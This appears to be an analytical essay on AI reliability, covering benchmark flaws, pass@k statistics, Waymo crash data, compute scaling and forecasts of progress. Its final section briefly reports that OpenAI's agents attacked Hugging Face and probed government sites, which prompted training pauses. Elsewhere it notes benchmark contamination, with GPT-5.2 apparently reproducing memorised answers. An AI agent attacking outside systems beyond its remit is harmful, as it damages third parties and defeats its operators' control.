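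Fitting a generally capable model to one firm's files, software and rules is largely a fixed cost. If setting up a system costs $20,000 and saves $100 per report, a firm that writes 1,000 reports a year recovers the money in ten weeks, while one that writes 40 needs five years. A model with the same success rate at both firms could therefore be worth installing only at the first. Results on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier, also vary with the set-up. Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's tests and 69% in Artificial Analysis's implementation.

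Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Using a chatbot is very different from handing it a whole job, though. On Claude.ai, the share of conversations in which users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November, even as the models kept improving. Failures also reduce the economic value of existing use. Anthropic halved its AI productivity forecasts after analysing how often Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

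But businesses don't always wait for AI to be reliable before they automate work with it. Anthropic classified three-quarters of one week's API exchanges as automation, though Claude judged only 49% of those exchanges successful. Some of the exchanges were steps in longer jobs that later steps could correct, and others were presumably cheap to retry. A company can automate at a success rate that no freelance client would tolerate if each failure costs a few cents and a program can detect it.

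## What it takes to show near-perfect performance

At 99% success a failure turns up once in 100 trials on average, so a short test can easily contain none. That makes a clean result weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is F, the chance of such a run is (1 − F)ⁿ. Statisticians usually quote the 95% upper limit, which is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is easy to remember:

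95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

Showing 99% success therefore takes about 300 clean trials, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. Each failure along the way adds to the bill.

| Failures seen | Upper limit | Trials to show 99% | Trials to show 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

A model whose true success rate is 99% has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, while a model at 99.9% has a 74% chance. So a model is likely to demonstrate a 99% success rate this way only if its true rate is well above 99%.

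Most test suites are too small to show even a 99% success rate. METR's has 228 tasks, and a perfect score would still leave a failure rate of 1.3% plausible. Running each task six times gives 1,368 attempts, but these provide much less evidence than 1,368 different tasks would, because a model that passes a task once usually passes it again.

Bigger tests are expensive when people have to judge the answers. Checking one GDPval deliverable takes an expert 109 minutes and costs $86, so 3,000 checks would take 5,450 hours and cost about $258,000. The prescription checker is even harder to test, because only dangerous prescriptions can show whether it misses dangerous ones. If one prescription in 100 contains a dangerous combination, a pharmacy would have to go through about 300,000 to find 3,000 dangerous ones, and somebody would need to know the right answer for each.

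### Tests that reject correct answers

A larger test doesn't help if some of its items mark every correct answer wrong, because even a perfect model would fail those items. Grading errors in the MIT survey limit the maximum score in the same way.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. To solve one, a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these problems. In one, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

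The auditors picked problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole test. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no correct solution could pass those 82, a perfect model would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failures, and as few as 14 of those might have been the model's own errors.

But models can score above that ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had been trained on the material. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out, and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. Every leading model the company checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. Because flawed tests lower the score and memorized answers raise it,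 the true failure rate could be well above or below the measured 19%.

OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of those broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken. Nobody reports a similar review of the other 445 tasks, so more may be broken.

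If all 249 broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above 66%. A score of 80.3% means the model passed at least 105 of them. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Flawed tests can therefore pass incomplete fixes as well as fail correct ones, and passing incomplete fixes is the more dangerous error when scores are near 100%.

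The mathematics test FrontierMath had similar trouble. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42% after a human review. The institute corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements.

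| Test | Which items the auditors examined | Flawed items | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 to 249 | 27–34% |
| FrontierMath | The full set of about 350 | 147 | 42% |

The shares are not comparable because only the FrontierMath review covered every item. Even a corrected benchmark can be too small to show near-perfect performance. The hardest tier of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, 41 of them private, and a perfect score on those 41 would still be compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

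### What remains after cleaning

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether flawed questions explain all the failures that remain on old, easy tests. They cleaned samples from 15 tests that many researchers considered solved. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected each question that at least one model got wrong. When a question was flawed, they corrected the official answer or removed the question.

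On SVAMP, a set of school word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 on 300 questions to 4.3 on the 273 left after the researchers removed bad questions. On GSM8K, which is slightly harder, it fell from 10.1 to 5.2. Bad questions thus accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent failures on SVAMP and half on GSM8K. Across the tests where the researchers could make the comparison, the share ranged from 0% to 93%.

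The remaining errors were real. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and "it" "got full of ink". Most of the models answered wrongly when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. The best model, a version of OpenAI's o1, made no errors on the cleaned SVAMP questions, which test primary-school arithmetic. By the 3/n rule, 273 correct answers with no errors demonstrate a success rate of at least 98.9%, just short of 99%. These were the models of January 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but a perfect score on the same 273 questions would still demonstrate only 98.9%.

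Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions on which at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They acknowledge that they could not catch a wrong official answer this way if every model matched it.

Some of the real failures followed a pattern. When the researchers asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Asking these models again would usually produce the same wrong answer.

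### Two systems with 90% success

Suppose two systems each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. One always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a tenth of the total. The other has a one in ten chance of failing on any invoice. A single run of a test gives both the same score.

| | Always fails on foreign currencies | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
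| Success at least once in three attempts | 90% | 99.9% |
| Success on all three attempts | 90% | 73% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 90% | 97% |

Retries make the erratic system very good if somebody can recognize a correct invoice. They don't help the other system, but it works without failures once a clerk takes over the foreign invoices.

An imperfect check makes the difference larger. Say a checker approves every correct invoice but also misses one faulty invoice in ten. With a single attempt, either system sends out faulty work 1% of the time and refers 9% of invoices to a clerk. Now allow up to three attempts before the clerk steps in. The erratic system still sends out faulty work about 1.1% of the time, and the clerk sees fewer than one invoice in 1,000. With the other system, faulty work rises to 2.7%, because every new attempt at a foreign invoice is another chance for a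 wrong one to slip past the checker. (This assumes that the checker's misses are independent. If it always misses the same error, retrying does no extra harm, but the error goes out every time.)

Checking would be cheaper if the model could do it itself. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. In recent models, average confidence matches average success much better than it used to, but that isn't enough to identify the wrong answers. A model that gets 90% of invoices right and states 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet the clerk can't tell which invoices to check. Models have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. They haven't noticeably improved on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and some of the newest models do worse there than earlier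 ones.

### What happens when researchers repeat the same task

Testers need to run each task several times to learn which kind of system they have, but many don't. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, says researchers too often report only an average, and too often from a single run.

Repeated runs give two further measures. One is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, which researchers write as pass@k. The other, pass^k, is the chance of succeeding every time. To estimate pass@k from c successes in N runs, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a standard formula:

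pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in five runs and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate is 70%. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k means the model can find solutions, but not reliably. Developers can try to train it to find them more often, but the gap doesn't predict or limit how well the trained model will do.

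*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the largest of these experiments, ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times per model. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.3% of attempts. It solved 84.8% of the tasks at least once, but only 44 tasks, or 8.7%, all 20 times. The published estimate of its chance of 20 straight successes is slightly higher, at 11.8%, because it gives some credit for 19 out of 20. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of attempts, 12 points more than GPT-5.2, but its estimated chance of 20 straight successes was 46.9%. In log-odds, that chance rose about four times as much as the average success rate.

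So consistency can improve faster than average success, though not automatically. Astra ranked only fifth on average success but second on 20 straight successes, behind Claude Opus 5 with 47.5%. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its estimated chance of 20 straight successes was only 17.6%. A user who can easily verify results might reasonably prefer Kimi K3, but a company that wants to run the system unsupervised would not.

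Rabanser and colleagues were more pessimistic. They ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each of GAIA's 165 tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench, leaving out another 24 τ-bench tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Average success rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability, which includes consistency, robustness and well-judged confidence, improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

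Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of consistency. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, but also if all five fail. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five becomes more useful, but its score drops from 1 to 0.04. A model that is improving on hard tasks will often pass through this stage. The score is useful for predicting what a system will do, but success on every run is a better guide to when failures will disappear.

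Two smaller experiments suggest that both kinds of failure are common. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five runs, and half of those passed every time. Most tasks hardly varied between runs, so a minority caused the instability. The share of unstable tasks ranged from 18% for one GPT model to 46% for Claude Sonnet. But the share was 25% in a separate set of runs with the same Sonnet configuration, so estimates of consistency are unreliable at this scale.

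*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, found more persistent failures. In one category of tasks, 11 of 13 agents didn't get any task right three times out of three. At least one agent failed all 18 tasks all three times, so more attempts would probably not have helped it.

All these repeats used identical instructions, but real customers word the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the requests without changing their meaning, and many models did noticeably worse, although they coped well with simulated software faults. A system that passes the same test 20 times may still fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

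### Driverless cars and the next nine

Driverless taxis have a public record of failures over several years, which AI office tools lack. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, counts crashes per million miles driven with nobody at the wheel and compares that rate with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Its crash data come from reports that federal regulators require, and include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

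Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. That is too few for a good baseline, because two collisions are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per million miles. The later comparisons with human drivers are more useful.

| Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | Airbag crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
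| 22 million (2024) | not given | 84% fewer | 73% fewer |
| 56 million (2025) | 85% fewer | not given | not given |
| 170 million (to December 2025) | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220.6 million (to March 2026) | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The first row comes from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*, and the second comes from a peer-reviewed study described in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The figures for 170 million miles were published by Waymo, and those for the latest period come from Waymo (2026).

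Another nine would require a tenfold cut in crashes. Between the first row and the last, injury crashes fell from 27% of the human rate to 18%, an improvement of about a sixth of a nine. Airbag crashes rose from 16% of the human rate to 18%. These are running totals, so early miles could hide later gains, but the effect is small. Without the first 22 million miles, and assuming a constant human rate, the figures would be about 17% for injury crashes and 18% for airbag crashes.

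The serious-injury rate improved more, from 15% of the human rate to 6%. But Waymo's published percentages imply only about three such crashes in 220 million miles, so one more or one fewer would change the figure a lot. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in several cities. In Los Angeles, 51.8 million miles without a serious-injury crash rule out a rate above about 0.06 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles without one rule out only rates above 0.56, so the cars could still be twice as dangerous as human drivers there, whose rate is 0.23.

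Karpathy argued that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. He told Patel that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in 2014, about nine years before the company reported its first million driverless miles. His estimate for Tesla works out to roughly two years per nine. Waymo's injury and airbag figures have not improved at anything close to that pace since 2024, even though its total mileage grew tenfold. If Waymo put at least as much work into safety as before, the later part of this nine has taken more work than his rule predicts.

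That inference is weak, though, because Waymo publishes crash data but not engineering hours, and some of the work went into new cities and more cars. The comparison has also changed. The benchmark now covers more places, and in June 2025 Waymo refocused its public figures on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

Crash counts may also have a floor, as error rates do on a test with broken items. Collisions in which one vehicle runs into the back of another account for 73 of Waymo's roughly 156 injury crashes. Their rate is only 48% below the human benchmark, compared with 96% below for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. If other drivers are hitting stationary or slowing Waymo cars, better software can prevent few of those crashes. The published record therefore doesn't settle whether each further nine of reliability takes equal work. It does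 show that a system can be far safer than people and then go nearly two years without a visible further nine on the most common kinds of serious crash.

Waymo's results also have limits. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts point out that the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Karpathy says people in remote centres assist driverless cars, so companies have partly moved the human out of sight, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system.

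### Why text tasks are different

An office can discard a bad AI draft and ask for another, but a driverless car can't undo a crash. If failures are random and easy to spot, a firm can retry them and get 99.9% reliability from a system that succeeds on 90% of attempts, without waiting for a better model. This is the main reason not to treat the slow progress of driverless cars as a forecast for office work. Copying software is also much cheaper than building cars, as Karpathy agreed. He was less sure about Patel's suggestion that language models come with the general understanding that car makers spent years building, since the models still have many gaps.

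His rough two years per nine at Tesla also isn't directly comparable to the 5.6 years that the MIT survey's formula implies. A car company works on one activity and can direct its engineers at whatever caused the last crash. The survey's figure averages over thousands of tasks that nobody was trying to perfect individually. A developer who concentrated on invoices might gain nines there much faster than the average without gaining any on tutoring plans.

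Evidence is harder to collect for text, however. A wrong figure in a memo can go unnoticed for years, unlike an airbag going off. A single office also seldom does any one task often enough to show a very low failure rate, whereas Waymo's cars repeat the same activity over hundreds of millions of miles. A firm that writes 1,000 reports a year would need three years without a failure to show 99.9% success on its own work, and by then it would probably have replaced the model several times.

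## Whether the recent pace can continue

The MIT projection assumes that new models will keep raising the log-odds of success on a median task by about 0.41 a year, as they did between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The statistical model tracks progress only by each AI model's release date, but time alone doesn't improve AI models. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), progress so far has come mainly from more computing power, more training data and more efficient algorithms. The pace will hold only if these gains continue at about the same rate, or if something else makes up the difference.

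Mertens and colleagues doubt that they will. Developers have already multiplied the computing power behind leading models by several powers of ten, and further increases may cost too much. Algorithmic progress "may be showing signs of slowing", and physical limits may limit further improvements in chips. Mertens and colleagues cite earlier research for each doubt. Neil Thompson, who worked on the survey, co-wrote all of the cited works except the one on chips, so they represent one group's view more than independent confirmation.

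### The price of a lower error rate

The oldest of these works, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), examined 1,058 research papers on tasks such as labelling photographs, answering questions and translating. It estimated that, on the photo-labelling test ImageNet, the computation a system needs grows with the ninth power of its performance. Halving the error rate therefore takes 2⁹, or about 500, times as much computation. A second estimate, based on the hardware that researchers used for training, put the power at about 14, which means that halving the error rate takes about 16,000 times as much computation.

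They then calculated what lower error rates would cost on the hardware of the time. The table uses the cheaper of their two projections.

| Test | Error rate in 2020 | Training cost in 2020 | Cost of a lower error rate | Cost of 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photo labelling) | 11.5% | $1 million | $100 billion for 5% | $100 billion billion |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 4.6% | $100,000 | $10 million for 2% | $10 billion |

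Thompson and colleagues gave these figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, not because they expected anyone to spend such sums. They concluded that progress along existing lines was rapidly becoming unsustainable.

Developers increased computation much further than the paper anticipated. The paper estimated that reaching 5% errors on ImageNet would take about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, which it considered prohibitive. By a rough public estimate, OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁷ to train GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. That is within a factor of three, although GPT-4.5 is a language model rather than a photo labeller. The paper was right that each halving of the error rate costs far more than the one before, but too pessimistic about what companies would be able and willing to pay. This is a reason for some caution about the same argument when the survey repeats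 it in 2026.

### How much of the progress came from computing power

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would matter most if computing power had produced most of the gains. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated its share of the gains from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to log-odds. Ten times as much training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer.

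The best model from the first year of the data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing. The best from the last nine months is GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The difference is 2.5 in log-odds.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Algorithmic progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
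| Everything particular to the model | −1.3 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. The last row is negative because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. In general, 80% to 90% of leading models' performance came from compute. This is good evidence for the survey's claim that slower growth in compute would slow progress at the frontier.

The size of the share is less certain. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, which came out 19 months earlier. At the usual growth rate for notable models, about 4.1-fold a year, compute would have grown roughly tenfold over those 19 months. Llama 2 is a poor starting point because OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a stronger model. The compute figures for many proprietary models are also outside estimates, though the main result held when the researchers excluded those models.

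A larger gap is that the analysis excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This takes extra compute for every answer, and the researchers had no data on how much. When they included ten reasoning models, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell. The survey's trend covers exactly the period in which reasoning models became dominant.

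Still, the estimates allow a rough calculation of how much compute the MIT projection would need. It assumes that job tasks respond to compute as MMLU-Pro questions do, and that nothing else improves after January 2026. For large models from major developers, ten times as much compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, so the table shows both values.

| Log-odds gained from tenfold compute | Growth needed each year | Total growth by January 2030 | Total growth by late 2034, for 99% success |
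|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (all models) | 3.3-fold | 120-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 0.47 (large models, major developers) | 7.5-fold | 3,300-fold | 50 million-fold |

Compute growth of 4.1-fold a year would be enough in the first row but far too slow in the second, where better algorithms would have to make up the difference. In both rows, compute has to grow by a larger factor after 2030 to reach 99% success than it does before 2030, and from a much larger base.

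### Algorithms that need scale

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by removing known improvements from a small language model and measuring how much extra compute it then needed to match its original performance. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold.

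Most of the missing gain appeared only when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The advantage grows to several hundredfold when extrapolated to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023. A change in how developers balance model size against training data also improves efficiency more at large scale. Together, these two changes make up 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

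The study extrapolates a long way, since its largest models had 29 million parameters. It also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning. Most importantly, it measures no slowdown in algorithmic progress. It only argues that limits on compute could cause one, because some improvements work only at large scale and researchers cannot recognize them in small experiments. The survey therefore cites the paper for more than it found. The paper does imply that a compute shortage would slow AI progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms, but it gives no separate reason to expect slower progress while compute keeps growing.

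The regression results of Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson give a better hint of a slowdown. By the period from late 2023 to mid-2024, shared algorithmic progress had made models 7.8 times as efficient as in the first year of the data. The figure for the following nine months was 7.5, so the estimates show no further gain across the field as a whole. Both figures are imprecise, and the exclusion of reasoning models matters here too, because researchers may have moved their efforts to reasoning, where gains were easier to find.

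### Chips, money and electricity

The survey cites John Shalf's *The future of computing beyond Moore's law* (2020) on the limits of hardware. Moore's law is the observation that chips double in performance roughly every two years at a fixed cost, as manufacturers shrink the transistors. Shalf expected that improvement to flatten by about 2025.

AI systems got so much more compute mainly because developers ran more machines for longer, not because transistors shrank. Thompson and colleagues report that the computing power behind leading systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. Moving to graphics chips brought a gain of only about 35-fold in total. Researchers trained a leading image model in 2012 on two graphics chips in under a week, while a successor in 2019 needed about 1,000 specialized chips for six days.

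A physical limit on chips would therefore slow AI mainly by making growth more expensive. Under Moore's law, chips improve about 32-fold in ten years, or 1.4-fold a year. If companies stopped increasing their spending and relied on Moore's law alone, compute would add about a quarter as much to the log-odds each year as it does when it grows 4.1-fold.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of that pays for serving customers instead of training new models, but the increase shows that money was not yet the constraint. Spending can't grow this fast for long, though. If it kept rising 77% a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year.

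Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) makes the most detailed case that the growth in compute can last until 2030. It considers electricity supply, chip production, training data and the delays that arise when huge numbers of chips exchange data. It concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by 2030, which would continue growth of about fourfold a year. This conclusion does not address whether investors will pay for such runs, and it does not extend to 2034, when the MIT formula reaches 99% success on the median task.

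### A trend that starts where progress sped up

The MIT trend may also be too steep because of when it begins. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of eight. Mertens and colleagues fitted their trend to a period starting that same month, so it may reflect only the fast period. If progress on job tasks also nearly doubled in speed that spring and later fell back, the yearly gain would drop from 0.41 to about 0.22, close to the half-pace scenario in which 99% success comes almost nine years later.

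The introduction of reasoning models could plausibly explain the change of pace. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, inside the fitted period. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. A tenfold increase adds 0.47 to 0.79 in log-odds, which could account for nearly all of the 0.51 that leading models gained in the survey over those five quarters. A developer can introduce reasoning only once, so this gain would not recur. But the estimate may not carry over to job tasks, because reasoning probably helps less with a staff memo than with a mathematical proof.

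Later results count against a quick return to the old pace. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, the month of the survey's most recent models, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. A separate Epoch estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Either the benefits of reasoning had not run out or something else had replaced them.

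A steady rise in the index is the same kind of trend that the MIT projection assumes. The index uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing in which the log-odds of success on a given test rise linearly with ability. But the slope differs from test to test, and nobody has estimated it for the survey's job tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch does not tie its scores to any outside unit such as human working time, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the scores harder to interpret. A model could gain 16 points by improving at mathematics and programming, even if managers accepted hardly any more of the staff schedules it produced.

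MIT FutureTech could test the argument about the fitted period with its own method. Its survey already includes some models from before that period. With enough graded answers from the leading models of 2022 and 2023, it could check whether success rates on job tasks began rising faster at the same time as Epoch's index.

### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani make the boldest case for a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted an S-curve to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, then flattened towards a plateau. A plateau in the horizon would mean that the log-odds of success on software tasks had stopped rising.

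A curve of this type is at half its maximum when it is steepest. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the implied maximum is at most about twice that, or less than five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in their data, already had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though with a very wide margin of error. METR measured a horizon of almost 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Even half of that would exceed the maximum, so the simple S-curve has failed.

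Their second model is harder to refute. It splits a model's horizon into a base ability and a boost from reasoning, and multiplies the two:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow an S-curve over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. In the fitted model, base ability improves fastest in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani also prove that the product of several such curves can grow roughly exponentially as long as new curves keep starting, and that it levels off after the last one. On this view, extending the exponential trend in METR's data assumes that breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning will keep arriving.

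The comparison of fits is weak evidence for either model. The average squared error was 27 for the simple S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. These errors are measured in minutes of task time, so the few longest horizons dominate them, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani concede that the comparison is unfair and that their models have more parameters. Later AI models also contradicted the simple S-curve, even though it had by far the smallest error.

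The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. METR's tests became unreliable above 16 hours that May, so they can hardly show which forecast was right. Progress did not appear to be slowing before then, as horizons had grown faster than either forecast. At METR's original seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about four hours by February 2026, a third of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The most recent growth was also harder to achieve, since Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily beyond that.

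Critics responded to the paper quickly, and sometimes too confidently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared, and calls this an effective debunking in real time. New AI models released in February could count against the simple S-curve, but not against a forecasting model that allowed for continued growth until July. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper at the top of a list of premature forecasts that a trend would level off, ahead of official forecasts that wrongly expected the yearly growth in new solar capacity to stop. These examples show that people often predict a plateau too early, but the list leaves out trends that did level off on time, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

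The underlying difficulty is that a distant plateau leaves almost no trace in the data. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the equation for growth towards a maximum K:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the level of AI capability and k the initial growth rate. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k × (1 − A/K). Growth is therefore 1% slower than on an exponential when A is 1% of the maximum, K, and 10% slower when A is 10% of it. With a few dozen models and wide margins of error, nobody could detect such small differences. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different growth curves fit METR's newer data about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's researchers wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether horizons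 will plateau.

The hypothesis therefore remains possible but has little direct support. Epoch's index kept rising steadily until September 2026, two months after the forecasts were due to diverge. Two months is too short to rule out a plateau, and a model released in September reflects earlier research.

### AI systems that do AI research

Progress could also speed up. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they are not independent evidence.

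If AI does more of the research, better AI can produce still better AI. In the simplest models, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a sign of where the model must break down. The more practical question is how much faster research goes when AI does a quarter of it.

If 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and that compute accounts for the rest. If progress on job tasks had the same split, and faster research sped up only algorithmic progress, overall progress would be about 16% faster. Success on the median task would then reach 99% a little over a year earlier than the MIT formula implies, so even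 this modest speed-up would exceed the "upper bound".

The actual effect could be smaller, because researchers need ideas and also computers to run experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that estimates of how easily research labour can replace research compute range from not at all to fairly easily. If it can't replace compute at all, adding AI researchers without adding chips achieves nothing.

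AI agents also still struggle with parts of research other than programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but Epoch's index is broader evidence, and its pace has not clearly increased since 2024 even though AI's part in research has grown a great deal. Any speedup from AI's larger part may take time to appear, since the models that scored highest in September 2026 were largely the product of earlier work.

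### Training pauses

Safety concerns began to slow progress in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a much broader pause in work on its most capable models, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

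The MIT trend includes no comparable pause, because its data end in 2025. If every leading developer stopped for six months and then carried on as before, the rest of the projection would be delayed by six months. The projected success rate for January 2030 would fall by little more than one percentage point. A pause by one company would matter less, since the trend follows the best models from any developer. Companies may also continue research and build data centres during a pause, so they could make up some of the lost time.

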